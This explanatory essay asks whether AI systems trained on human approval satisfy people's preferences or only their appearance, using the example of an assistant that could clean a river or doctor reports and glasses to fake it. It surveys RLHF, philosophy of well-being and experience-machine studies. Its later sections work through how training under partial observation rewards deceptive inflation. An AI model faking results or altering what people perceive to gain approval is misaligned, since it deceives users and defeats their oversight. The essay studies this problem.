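# Preference satisfaction as a target for AI systems when the AI mediates what people perceive

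## What satisfying a preference means when an AI shows people the world

Preference satisfaction is a proposed goal for AI systems, in which a system finds out what a person prefers and helps to bring it about. Economists and philosophers had long used the idea to explain what makes a person's life go well. Developers of AI assistants apply a version of it when they train models on people's judgements of which answer is better. The goal becomes harder to apply when the assistant also supplies much of what a person knows about the results. People read its summaries and act on the items it selects, and those who wear smart glasses may see a street through its display. Such an assistant can win approval either by bringing about what the person wanted or by making it seem that this has happened.

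Suppose a woman wants the river near her home to be clean, and she cares about the river itself, the fish in it and the children who swim there, so a pleasant view alone isn't what she wants. Her AI assistant can spend some of her money, collects the monthly water quality reports for her, and runs the display of her glasses. It could pay a contractor to clear out the waste. It could also rewrite the reports and have the glasses show clear water where the water is brown. Either way, she walks along the bank, sees a clean river, reads good figures at home and gives the assistant a thumbs-up, so the developer receives the same feedback in both cases.

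The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. Most philosophers take the things ranked to be propositions. The woman ranks "the river is clean" above "the river is dirty". She may also like "the river looks clean to me", but that is a different proposition, which can be true when the river is not clean.

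*Preference satisfaction* means that what she prefers actually happens, whether or not she knows it. The philosopher Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives this as the standard condition in theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, and it doesn't require any feeling of fulfilment. If the contractor finishes while she is abroad, her preference is satisfied that day. *Felt satisfaction* is her belief or feeling that she has got what she wanted, and the glasses can produce it in an afternoon. In ordinary life the two usually occur together, because people find out about rivers by looking at them. *Mediated perception*, meaning whatever a person learns about the world through a system that selects, summarises, alters or invents it, can produce one without the other. An *approval signal* is any human response that a developer treats as evidence of preference, such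 as the thumbs-up, a click, a rating or her continued use of the product.

### How approval becomes a reward

Approval signals matter because developers train on them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. The motivation was that some goals are hard to write down. A programmer who wants a robot to clean a table has to write a formula for "clean" in terms of the robot's sensors, and the robot may then score well on the formula "without actually satisfying our preferences".

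Their solution was to ask people. A contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal, or said that no comparison was possible. A neural network then learned to score clips in a way that predicted these choices. The rule that connects scores with choices goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

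Here r(A) is the total score of clip A. The rule predicts an even split if the scores are equal, and predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time if A leads by one point. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both clips doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, while the agent practises whatever earns a high predicted score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

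Developers of language models kept this scheme but replaced the clips with written answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The developer first trains a model to answer questions. People then compare its answers, and a second model, usually a copy of the first, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. This second model is called the *preference model*, or reward model in Lambert's usage. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score well. Some later methods train directly on the comparisons without a separate preference model, so they still depend on human judgments.

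RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, mentions synthetic training data that developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave, but still gives human feedback a central role. Verifiable rewards would not obviously help with the river, because a program can check a sum but can't check the water unless someone puts an instrument in it.

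The preference model therefore learns from what people chose after looking at something. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the contractor saw only the clip, and the learned score was a function of the agent's observations and actions. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". In the woman's case, the proxy is her verdict on what the reports and the glasses showed her, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to measure the river.

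### Three routes to the same thumbs-up

An assistant can earn her approval by changing the river, changing what she perceives or believes about it (as the doctored reports do), or changing what she wants. Over some months of conversation, it might persuade her that the state of a river is no concern of hers, or that a working river ought to look brown. She would then see the dirty water accurately and approve.

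Sharma and colleagues distinguish the last two of these routes with the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or he might know that the forest matters ecologically, but come under pressure in the conversation to adopt the view that economic needs override environmental protection, so that his judgement of what matters is no longer his own.

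The boundary is not always clean, because preferences depend partly on beliefs. If the assistant falsely tells the woman that a clean-up would kill the fish, she will stop wanting one, even though her values have not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates models in which a preference changes because beliefs change from models in which a person's basic evaluations change. A rough test is whether accurate information would restore the old preference. It probably would in the fish example, but if months of persuasion have left her indifferent to rivers, a correct laboratory report will not make her want a clean-up again.

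People's preferences can also change without anyone tricking them. Tastes mature, and people learn to like things by trying them. A developer who forbade an assistant to affect what people want at all would rule out most good conversation.

### Four forms of mediation

Painting over the water is an extreme case. A system can also *select*, which means determining which items reach a person at all. The assistant could pass on only the reports from the sampling point above the factory outfall, and every figure she read would still be correct. TikTok's For You page is a familiar example of a system that selects. In *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!*, Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues (2025) describe sliders that let its users ask for more or less of a topic such as current affairs. But they write that on social media in general, users have little or no control over what the recommender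 filters out.

*Summarising* replaces a long text with a short one. "Water quality was good in most months" can mislead a reader without being false if the underlying table shows sewage in two months. But a good summary may leave her better informed than two hundred pages of tables that she would never have opened. Chat assistants summarise whenever they read web pages and answer from them. Lambert lists both summarisation and question-answering from web information among the domains where RLHF succeeded early.

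*Altering* changes how a person perceives something that is really there. Headsets such as Apple's Vision Pro can alter a whole scene by adding virtual content or by hiding or replacing objects. An experimental shopping system from the same research group fades out foods that it classes as unhealthy for the wearer. Much of this is harmless or useful. Strecker and colleagues mention an overlay that makes a light switch easier to notice as a room gets dark. They also mention replacing the colour scheme of everything in view, which is nearly enough to make a brown river look blue.

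*Inventing* supplies something that has no original, such as test results from a laboratory that never received a sample. Assistants in ordinary use sometimes come close to it. Among 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found some in which the assistant endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". The assistant presumably had only the user's account to go on, so it had no independent evidence for what it confirmed. Such cases are rare, and the researchers rated fewer than one conversation in a thousand as having severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

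These forms overlap, since a summary also selects, and glasses that hide a drainpipe both select and alter. How much the woman can check matters more than which form the assistant uses. A false picture may last less than a day if she can take off the glasses or dip a test strip in the water, but it may last for years if the assistant also orders the test strips and reads the colours to her.

### Which preferences?

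"What she prefers" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a designer might align an AI system with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Three kinds of preference recur in such discussions. *Revealed* preferences are those an observer infers from what a person does, including giving a thumbs-up. *Stated* preferences are those a person puts into words. *Considered* preferences are those a person would hold given adequate information and reflection.

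People don't always reward what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said how much each of seven qualities mattered to them in an AI answer, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. They rated the importance of being factual and informative at 89 out of 100 on average. But features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were associated with the answers' scores at least as strongly as text-based measures of the seven qualities were. People who put more weight on a quality did favour answers from models that *other people* had perceived as strong in it. The ratings therefore reflected something people had asked for, but as they perceived it.

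This doesn't justify relying on words alone. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written statements, apparently because they found their preferences hard to put into words. Many misjudged which method worked better for them and delegated to the less accurate agent.

Behaviour has its own weakness as evidence of what people prefer. Gabriel, drawing on work on inferring goals from observed conduct, notes that any behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The woman's thumbs-up fits a preference for the sight of a clean river as well as it fits a preference for a clean river. To tell these apart, an observer has to know what she believed when she pressed the button, since people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their wants. Usually the observer can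 assume that she believed roughly what she saw, and that what she saw was real. The observer can no longer assume this when an assistant edits what she sees.

Gabriel has another worry about revealed preferences, which applies even when nobody is deceived. People adapt to deprivation, and may want less because they have come to think they can't hope for more. Someone who has lived beside a polluted river for thirty years may never ask for a clean one, and an assistant that inferred her preferences from her behaviour would do nothing about the river.

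Revealed preferences look like the weakest target when the system controls the evidence, since the signal rises whether the water improves or only the picture of it does. The woman's stated wish is at least about the right thing, the river. But someone has to judge whether the wish has come true, and if she does, she will rely on the reports and the glasses. Considered preferences seem safer. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, defines them as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information", and with that information the woman would know what the glasses were doing. But nobody can observe those preferences directly, so somebody has to estimate them, starting from a woman whose information has come through the assistant.

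## Whether preferences are met by the world or by how it seems

If the assistant fakes the river, the woman believes that she has got what she wanted. A short argument supports the claim that she hasn't:

1. Many preferences are about states of the world.
2. Such a preference is satisfied only if that state obtains.
3. A system that controls what a person perceives can leave the state as it was while making it seem to have changed.

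So the system can make someone feel satisfied without satisfying their preference. This does not show how often that happens or whether the woman is any worse off for it, which depends on what makes a life go well.

### Testing the premises

One way to deny that preferences are about the world is to hold that people want only pleasure. *The Experience Machine*, Buscicchi's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the philosopher Matthew Silverstein's 2000 argument that pleasure determines how all desires form. But a desire that formed through pleasure can still be for something else. The woman may have come to care about the river through happy afternoons there as a child, and what she wants now is clean water. People also leave money in their wills for results they will never see. Anyone who thinks pleasure is the only goal has to explain such choices by unconscious motives,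 which Buscicchi objects are unproven. Still, though many preferences are about the world, some are not. Someone who wants a restful hour beside water may care only about how the hour feels.

The second premise follows almost entirely from what "satisfied" means. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, illustrates the point with twins, adapting a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives a long and happy life. Scientists attach her sister Polly at birth to a machine that gives her exactly the experiences Molly has. Both want to visit Japan. Molly goes, while Polly only has experiences like those of going, so Polly's desire is frustrated even though she is sure she has been there.

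People can disagree about whether the world is in a given state. If the contractor removes the rubbish from the river but leaves the sewage, he and the woman may argue about whether the river is now clean. But they would be arguing about the water, which the settings of her glasses don't change.

Some theorists hold that a person's life improves when she believes that she is getting what she wants, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls subjective desire-satisfactionism. This is a theory about felt satisfaction. Whether or not it is right about what is good for people, it gives no reason to think that the river is clean.

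The third premise is about cause and effect, and it is clearly true for the river, since the display changes the light that reaches her eyes but not the water. It fails for some other preferences. A shopkeeper who wants a good reputation wants other people to believe certain things, so an assistant that feeds them invented praise gives him that reputation. Appearances can also change the world indirectly. False reports of a recovering river might attract anglers who then protect it, though the opposite effect seems more likely, because a woman who thinks the river is clean will stop writing to the council about it. None of these cases refutes the premise, which is only that a system can leave the state unchanged.

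### Desire-satisfaction theories of well-being

Whether she has what she wanted is a separate question from whether having it is good for her. *Desire-satisfaction theories* connect the two, because on these theories a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a paper on whether AI agents can have well-being, collects the main reasons for accepting such a theory. One comes from Peter Railton, who held that what is good for someone must have some connection to what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. A list of objectively good things could include things that don't appeal to her. Another reason comes from Fred Feldman's imaginary philosopher Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet instead of sensory pleasure, gets it, and dies content. His life seems to have gone well with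 hardly any sensory pleasure.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Some count only considered preferences, often called idealised desires. Heathwood counts only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, not things she is merely disposed to pursue. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a man who compulsively turns on any radio he sees is off. He may turn on fifty in a day without benefiting from any of them. Some clicks on a news feed may be like this, and a developer who counts them would not be measuring anything a desire theorist cares about.

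On the standard theory, the woman with the doctored glasses is worse off than she thinks. If the contractor finishes while she is abroad and she never hears of it, she is better off than she thinks. Many people accept the first verdict but resist the second. The best-known example of the second kind is the stranger on the train, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the man never learns that the stranger later recovers. If every satisfied desire improves a life, the recovery made the man's life better, which is hard to believe.

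Parfit rejected the unrestricted theory for this reason and described a narrower one that counts only preferences about a person's own life. It is unclear whether the woman's preference about a river near her home would qualify. If it doesn't, a real clean-up may do nothing for her well-being, though it would still satisfy her preference and help the children who swim there. Parfit's example is therefore a reason to deny that every satisfied preference benefits the person who has it, but not a reason to think that the man would have benefited from a forged letter about the stranger's recovery.

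### The experience requirement

Another response to the case of the stranger is to add the condition that a satisfied desire benefits a person only if it affects her experience. This is the *experience requirement*, a phrase that Hawkins traces to the philosopher James Griffin. She finds that some writers use it to mean that a good life must contain good experiences, while others mean that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it enters the person's experience. She recommends keeping the phrase for the second idea.

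A theory of well-being can give experience a central place without making it all that matters. L. W. Sumner, for example, identified well-being with authentic happiness. He held that a person must be happy for her life to go well, but that happiness doesn't fully count if it depends on false information. So facts she never discovers can make her worse off than she thinks, but not better off. On his view, the woman at the faked river would be worse off than she thinks.

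To show the effect of the requirement, the table combines whether the river is clean with whether the woman is right about it. "Clean but unknown" means that she still thinks the river is dirty, and "dirty but hidden" is the faked river. Hawkins ranks four cases of this kind for the first two views. The other rankings follow from the definitions, if frustrated preferences that a person knows about count against her.

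| What matters for her well-being | Ranking of the four cases |
|---|---|
| Only whether she gets what she desires | Clean and known, and clean but unknown, tie for best; the two dirty cases tie for worst |
| Only whether she knows the facts | Clean and known, and dirty and known, tie for best; the other two tie for worst |
| Whether she gets what she desires, but only if she knows | Clean and known is best; clean but unknown, and dirty but hidden, count for nothing; dirty and known is worst |
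| Only how things seem to her | Clean and known, and dirty but hidden, tie for best; the other two tie for worst |

The faked river is as good for her as a clean one only on the last view. Someone who adds the experience requirement to a desire theory holds the third view, on which she benefits only if the river is clean and she is aware that it is. The glasses give her something that feels like awareness, but the river isn't clean. To make the appearance sufficient, a theorist would have to drop the requirement that the river be clean, leaving a theory about mental states only.

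The third view has the awkward consequence of ranking a dirty river that the woman doesn't know about above one that she does. If the assistant couldn't clean the river, then on this view it would spare her a loss by keeping her ignorant. A strict experience requirement can therefore give the assistant a reason to conceal bad news, yet it gives no credit for a clean river that she never learns about. Hawkins describes this view without defending it.

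### The experience machine

Much of the debate about mental-state theories starts from a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked by stimulating their brains. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank, and they would not remember entering it. Nozick asked whether the reader would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, because they want to do certain things, be a certain kind of person, and have contact with something that people did not make.

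Hawkins reconstructs the argument this way. If only experiences mattered for well-being, most people would want to plug in, but most don't, so more than experience matters. She is not convinced, mainly because people can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. They may fear a malfunction or have duties to their children. She would refuse because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, even if knowing did her no good. A researcher who wanted to count only the self-interested refusals would already need a theory of well-being to identify them.

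Hawkins also distinguishes the claim that life in the experience machine is not the best life from the stronger claim that it is terrible. The first claim is enough for an argument against mental-state theories. Someone can think reality matters and still advise a destitute and friendless person to plug in.

Nozick's experience machine is often taken as an argument for desire theories, since most people want real friends and the machine can't provide them. But some people would like to plug in, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a standard desire theory implies that the machine would be good for them. In *Experience Machine* (2016), a survey of the debate, Bramble reads Nozick as arguing against desire theories as well as hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect well-being.

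Nozick's case also differs from the river. His reader chooses the machine knowing what it is, and everything in it is unreal, whereas the woman chose nothing and most of what she believes is true. Her situation is closer to that of a businessman the philosopher Shelly Kagan described in 1994. In one version of his life, his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, they deceive him for their own gain, and he never finds out. Both lives feel the same to him, but most readers judge the honest one better. Readers don't have to imagine future technology to understand this case, and fear of leaving a familiar life plays no part in it.

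Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that moral judgements distort these comparisons. When a real life is compared with a matching life lived in a machine, the real one also does good for other people, so readers may be rating its contribution to the world. In the businessman's case, disgust at the deceivers might have a similar effect. In the river case, it is hard to set aside the fish and the swimmers when judging how the woman herself is doing.

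### What people choose in surveys

Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse the experience machine because they value reality or because they don't want to give up the lives they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked undergraduates whether they would leave such a machine. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger tells participants that, because of a mix-up, their whole lives so far have been a computer program, and asks whether they want to be unplugged. One group learned nothing about their real lives. Another learned that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

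Only half of the participants chose to leave the machine for Monaco, though nearly everyone should have if reality were what mattered most. De Brigard attributed this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) supports this explanation with findings from outside philosophy. Researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about a tenth took the chance to swap.

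But status quo bias can't fully explain De Brigard's results. The machine was the status quo for all his groups, yet the share choosing reality rose from 13% when real life was in prison to 50% when it was in Monaco. His groups were also small, with 24 students in each, so 13% is three people and the 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

Weijers then tried to remove the bias from both sides. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in August 2012. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 preferred reality. Others read about Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. Boris must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he won't remember choosing. Participants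 had to ignore the effects on his family and on society and say "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself", and 54.5% chose the machine.

Nozick's scenario differs from this one in several ways, and Weijers tested the differences in stages. His later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), report that removing distractions such as doubts about the technology moved 16% of answers towards the machine. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself moved another 12%, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality moved 12% more. The last two changes were aimed at status quo bias, so the bias seems to explain a good part of the resistance to the machine, but by no means all of it.

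Boris would have much more fun in the machine, however. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argued that someone could value reality and still think that this much extra pleasure outweighs it. When he changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people surveyed on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, said that Boris should choose the real life.

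| Experiment | Choice | Participants | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's scenario | Whether to enter a machine | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard, no details | Whether to leave a machine for an undescribed real life | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard, prison | Whether to leave a machine for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard, Monaco | Whether to leave a machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
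| Weijers, Boris | Which life is best for a stranger who is happier in the machine | 77 students | 45.5% |
| Rowland, Boris | Which life is best for a stranger who is equally happy in both | 81 online workers | 90% |
| Weijers, updated machine | Whether to accept a permanent place in a machine | 140 online workers | 58% |
| Weijers, family gone | The same, after family and friends have entered machines of their own | 101 online workers | 32% |

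(Rowland reports 82 participants for Weijers's Boris case. Weijers's own notes give 77, which fits the percentage.)

The last two rows follow up the philosopher Basil Smith's objection that De Brigard's participants would lose their existing relationships if they left the machine. When their families had gone into machines, most of Weijers's participants wanted to go in too, although they would meet only simulated versions of their families. Much of the contact with reality that people value may be contact with particular people. These figures come from conference slides, so they deserve less weight than the published experiments.

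Smith also repeated one of De Brigard's reversed scenarios with a more varied sample from two countries. About 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students in a similar version emphasizing that real life would be unfamiliar. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants accepted a machine but 53% accepted a pill that produced pleasant experiences. The pill doesn't change how people perceive the world, so the comparison suggests that some of the resistance is to false perception rather than artificial pleasure. Participants may also have accepted the pill more readily because people are used to taking pills.

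Rowland's version is closest to the river case, because the woman's walk along the bank looks the same to her whether the contractor or the glasses did the work. But his result is less impressive than 90% suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry criticises him for not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. It also describes a "freebie problem": if choosing reality would not make Boris less happy, anyone who thinks reality might matter even slightly should choose it. Rowland replies to the first criticism that he asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference.

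An assistant can use the survey's result for cases where the real thing costs nothing extra. If it can clean the river as cheaply as it can fake the view, it has no good reason to fake it. But the real thing usually costs more, and the survey doesn't measure how much more people would pay.

### Which replies reach the faked river

A hedonist can accept the opening argument and still deny that it matters to the woman's well-being. If only pleasure and pain count, a river that only looks clean is as good for her as a clean one, provided she never finds out, and better if it leaves her with money for other pleasures. This reply applies to the river case, but it is a reason to give up preference satisfaction as the goal. A developer who accepts it should say that the product aims to make people feel good. Even then, hedonists who care about everyone's pleasure would have to count the children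 who fall ill from the water.

The reply that some preferences are about experience applies only if hers was one of them. If she had asked for a prettier walk, the glasses would have given her what she wanted, just as a recording of rain satisfies someone who finds the sound soothing. As a quick check, we can ask whether the assistant could tell her what it had done without spoiling it. The person with the recording knows that it isn't raining. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) offers Second Life, an online virtual world, as a real-world parallel to the machine, but Second Life users also know that they are in a virtual world. People may knowingly choose filters for many good reasons, but the woman with the doctored reports did not choose one.

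If she learned after ten years that the water had been brown all along, status quo bias might lead her to ask the assistant to leave the display as it was. De Brigard's results make that quite believable. But her answer would be about what she wants to look at from now on, and would not show that the river had been clean or that her old wish for a clean one had been an illusion.

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a different kind of reply in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual things are real digital objects, which exist in a computer and have effects. If people had spent their whole lives in a simulation, most of their ordinary beliefs would still be true, because words such as "river" would refer to the digital rivers they had always dealt with. This challenges what Hawkins says about Polly. If Polly's machine runs a lasting virtual world, rather than merely playing back her sister's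 experiences, then perhaps when she says "Japan" she means a place in that world, and she has been there.

Chalmers's view that virtual objects are real doesn't help with the woman's river. She learned the word "river" from a physical river and wants that river to be clean. The blue water in her display may be a real digital object, but it covers brown water that children swim in. Chalmers also accepts that a virtual thing need not be a genuine thing of its kind, so a virtual car need not be a car. His view would matter if she had wanted something that can exist digitally, such as a beautiful river in a game.

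### What intuitions can establish

Philosophers long treated Nozick's experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, and Weijers lists more than two dozen who wrote as if it were. In the more careful version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that reality is good for people. That argument is weaker if something else explains people's answers, and experiments have supplied some serious alternatives. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as worries that the machine might fail. Guido Löhr (2018) found that professional philosophers made similar mistakes about as often as other people, and were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the thought experiment.

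People are no more consistent about general principles. Weijers reports that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event can affect how well their lives go if they never experience any effect of it. They then often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their backs. He concludes that his Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

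These doubts matter much less when the goal is to satisfy preferences. To refute hedonism, a philosopher has to infer what is good for people from what they care about, and the biases threaten that inference. A developer who wants to give people what they prefer needs to know only what they care about. If most people object to an undetected fake even when it would make them no less happy, that is direct evidence of a preference, whichever theory of well-being is right. But it is still evidence about strangers in invented stories, and the answers change a lot with the wording. To find out what this woman wants from her river, someone has to ask her while she knows what the glasses can do.

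## Why training on approval rewards good appearances

Developers seldom collect approval signals that carefully. A rater compares two attempts at a task based on what she saw of each, which may have been only a small part. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT answering from web pages that the user never sees. The user can still press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on the result. The problem is worse with agents that carry out long tasks, because their evaluators may not have the time or capacity to check everything the agents did, as *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out.

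Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of RLHF under these conditions, in which training selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater. Sometimes that is also the best behaviour by her own standard. They prove that when it isn't, the trained system either leads her to overrate its behaviour more than she would overrate the best behaviour, or gives up something she values so that she underrates its behaviour less.

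### True return and apparent return

The model starts from a course of events, s, which is everything that happens in one attempt at a task. Its *true return*, G(s), is how good s is by the person's own standard, given everything that happened. The person doesn't see s itself. She sees an observation, O(s), such as a log file or the view through her glasses, and she forms a belief about what lies behind it. B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to the course of events s′ after seeing o. The *apparent return* of s is the true return she expects, given that belief:

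apparent return of s = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

G is the same function in both quantities, so when she believes a false appearance, she applies the same values to a mistaken idea of what happened.

Suppose that a clean river is worth 10 to the woman and that the assistant has three options. It can pay the contractor, which costs 4 and has a 60% chance of cleaning the river. It can filter her view, which costs 1 and always makes the water look clean. Or it can do nothing, which costs nothing. She never sees what the assistant spends. If she sees a clean river, she assigns probability q to the contractor having cleaned it and 1 − q to the view being fake. If she sees a dirty river, she assumes that the assistant did nothing.

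| What happens | True return | What she sees | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor succeeds | 10 − 4 = 6 | Clean river | 7q − 1 |
| The contractor fails | −4 | Dirty river | 0 |
| The assistant filters her view | −1 | Clean river | 7q − 1 |
| The assistant does nothing | 0 | Dirty river | 0 |

A clean view could come from a real clean-up, which is worth 6, or from a filter, which is worth −1. If she gives the clean-up probability q, she expects 6q − (1 − q) = 7q − 1.

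Lang and colleagues assume that what a person sees depends only on the state of the world. They leave out systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely tells him they are growing. The river example still fits their model if the state of the world includes the glasses' settings.

The −1 for filtering is probably too high, because it counts only the price of the filter. If the woman lets her grandchildren swim because the water looks clean, the true return is much lower. *RLHS* (2025) similarly criticizes the model for leaving out what people do after the interaction and how that affects them. It also treats people's mistakes in predicting later outcomes as a separate problem from their seeing too little.

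### Why RLHF maximises apparent return

Lang and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry rule for connecting scores with choices, but assume that the rater can only go by apparent returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (apparent return of A − apparent return of B)))

β measures how consistently she picks the option that looks better to her. With β = 1, this is Christiano and colleagues' formula with apparent returns as the scores.

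The standard training procedure assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats her choices as evidence about true returns. But applying the formula in reverse to how often she prefers A to B gives only the difference between their apparent returns. With unlimited comparisons, the procedure therefore recovers the apparent return of every course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. Reinforcement learning then looks for the *policy*, or rule for what the system does in each situation, with the highest average score.

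Suppose β = 1 and q = 0.8, which makes her fairly trusting. If she compares a successful clean-up with a filtered view, she sees a clean river both times and picks each half the time, though their true returns differ by 7. If she compares the filtered view with doing nothing, she picks the filter about 99% of the time, even though doing nothing was better for her. A preference model that fits these choices perfectly will give the filter and the clean-up the same score. The system will then get that score for filtering even when nobody is watching, because the mistake is already in the preference model.

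*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion within a more general theory. When the rater sees only part of what happens, classical RLHF infers the apparent return. Lang and colleagues show that methods that train directly on comparisons have the same problem, because they implicitly fit the same function.

These results apply to a learner with unlimited data that fits the rater's choices exactly. Real networks fit them imperfectly, and may happen to generalise in a way that favours true returns. Some research on training strong models with weaker supervisors relies on this possibility. A developer could also build a model of the rater's beliefs into the training, but this solves the problem only in some cases. Without favourable generalisation or such a model, the data do not favour cleaning a river over showing the rater a picture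 of a clean one.

### How suspicious the woman would have to be

Each of the three policies has an average true return and an average apparent return. Paying the contractor gives her a clean view 60% of the time, so its apparent return is 0.6(7q − 1).

| Policy | True return | Apparent return | At q = 0.8 | At q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the contractor | 2 | 0.6(7q − 1) | 2.76 | −0.18 |
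| Filter her view | −1 | 7q − 1 | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying the contractor is the best option by her own standard, and filtering is the worst. But at q = 0.8, filtering scores higher than the clean-up (4.6 against 2.76) because the filter never fails.

Now suppose she reads about doctored displays and grows suspicious. As q falls, the scores for filtering and the clean-up both fall, but filtering stays ahead until q reaches 1/7, where all three policies tie at zero. Below 1/7, she takes a clean view as bad news, so doing nothing scores best. Paying the contractor never scores higher than both alternatives, whatever the value of q.

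The exact numbers don't matter much. Her feedback can depend only on whether she sees a clean river or a dirty one. Filtering always produces the clean view, doing nothing always produces the dirty one, and paying the contractor produces a mixture of the two. The average score for paying the contractor therefore lies between the scores for the other two options, so it can't be higher than both. Lang and colleagues describe an abstract example with the same structure, in which no pattern of answers from the rater would lead RLHF to the best action, even if she chose them with that aim.

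She would also need to be very suspicious before filtering stopped being worthwhile. If she reasons by Bayes' rule, q = 1/7 means that, before looking, she thought the assistant was more than three times as likely to fake the view as to pay for a clean-up, and few people would keep an assistant they trusted so little.

Unlike suspicion, better evidence would help. If she could read a bank statement that the assistant could not alter, she would know whether it had spent 4, 1 or nothing. She could then tell all four courses of events apart, so the apparent returns would equal the true ones and paying the contractor would have the highest score, 2.

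### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error to describe how a policy misleads people. The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent return, or zero if it doesn't. For a policy, each error is the average over all the courses of events that might happen under it.

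At q = 0.8, the filtered view looks worth 4.6 to the woman but is worth −1, so she overestimates it by 5.6. She also misjudges the honest policy of paying the contractor. When he succeeds, she underestimates the result by 1.4 because she half suspects a fake. When he fails, she overestimates it by 4 because she doesn't know that the money is gone. Averaged over both outcomes, her overestimation error for this policy is 1.6 and her underestimation error is 0.84. So people can overrate an assistant even when it is doing the best it can for them.

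A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has a higher apparent return and a higher average overestimation error. Filtering does so relative to paying the contractor, with an apparent return of 4.6 against 2.76 and an average overestimation error of 5.6 against 1.6. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because they follow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. That definition doesn't require an intent to deceive.

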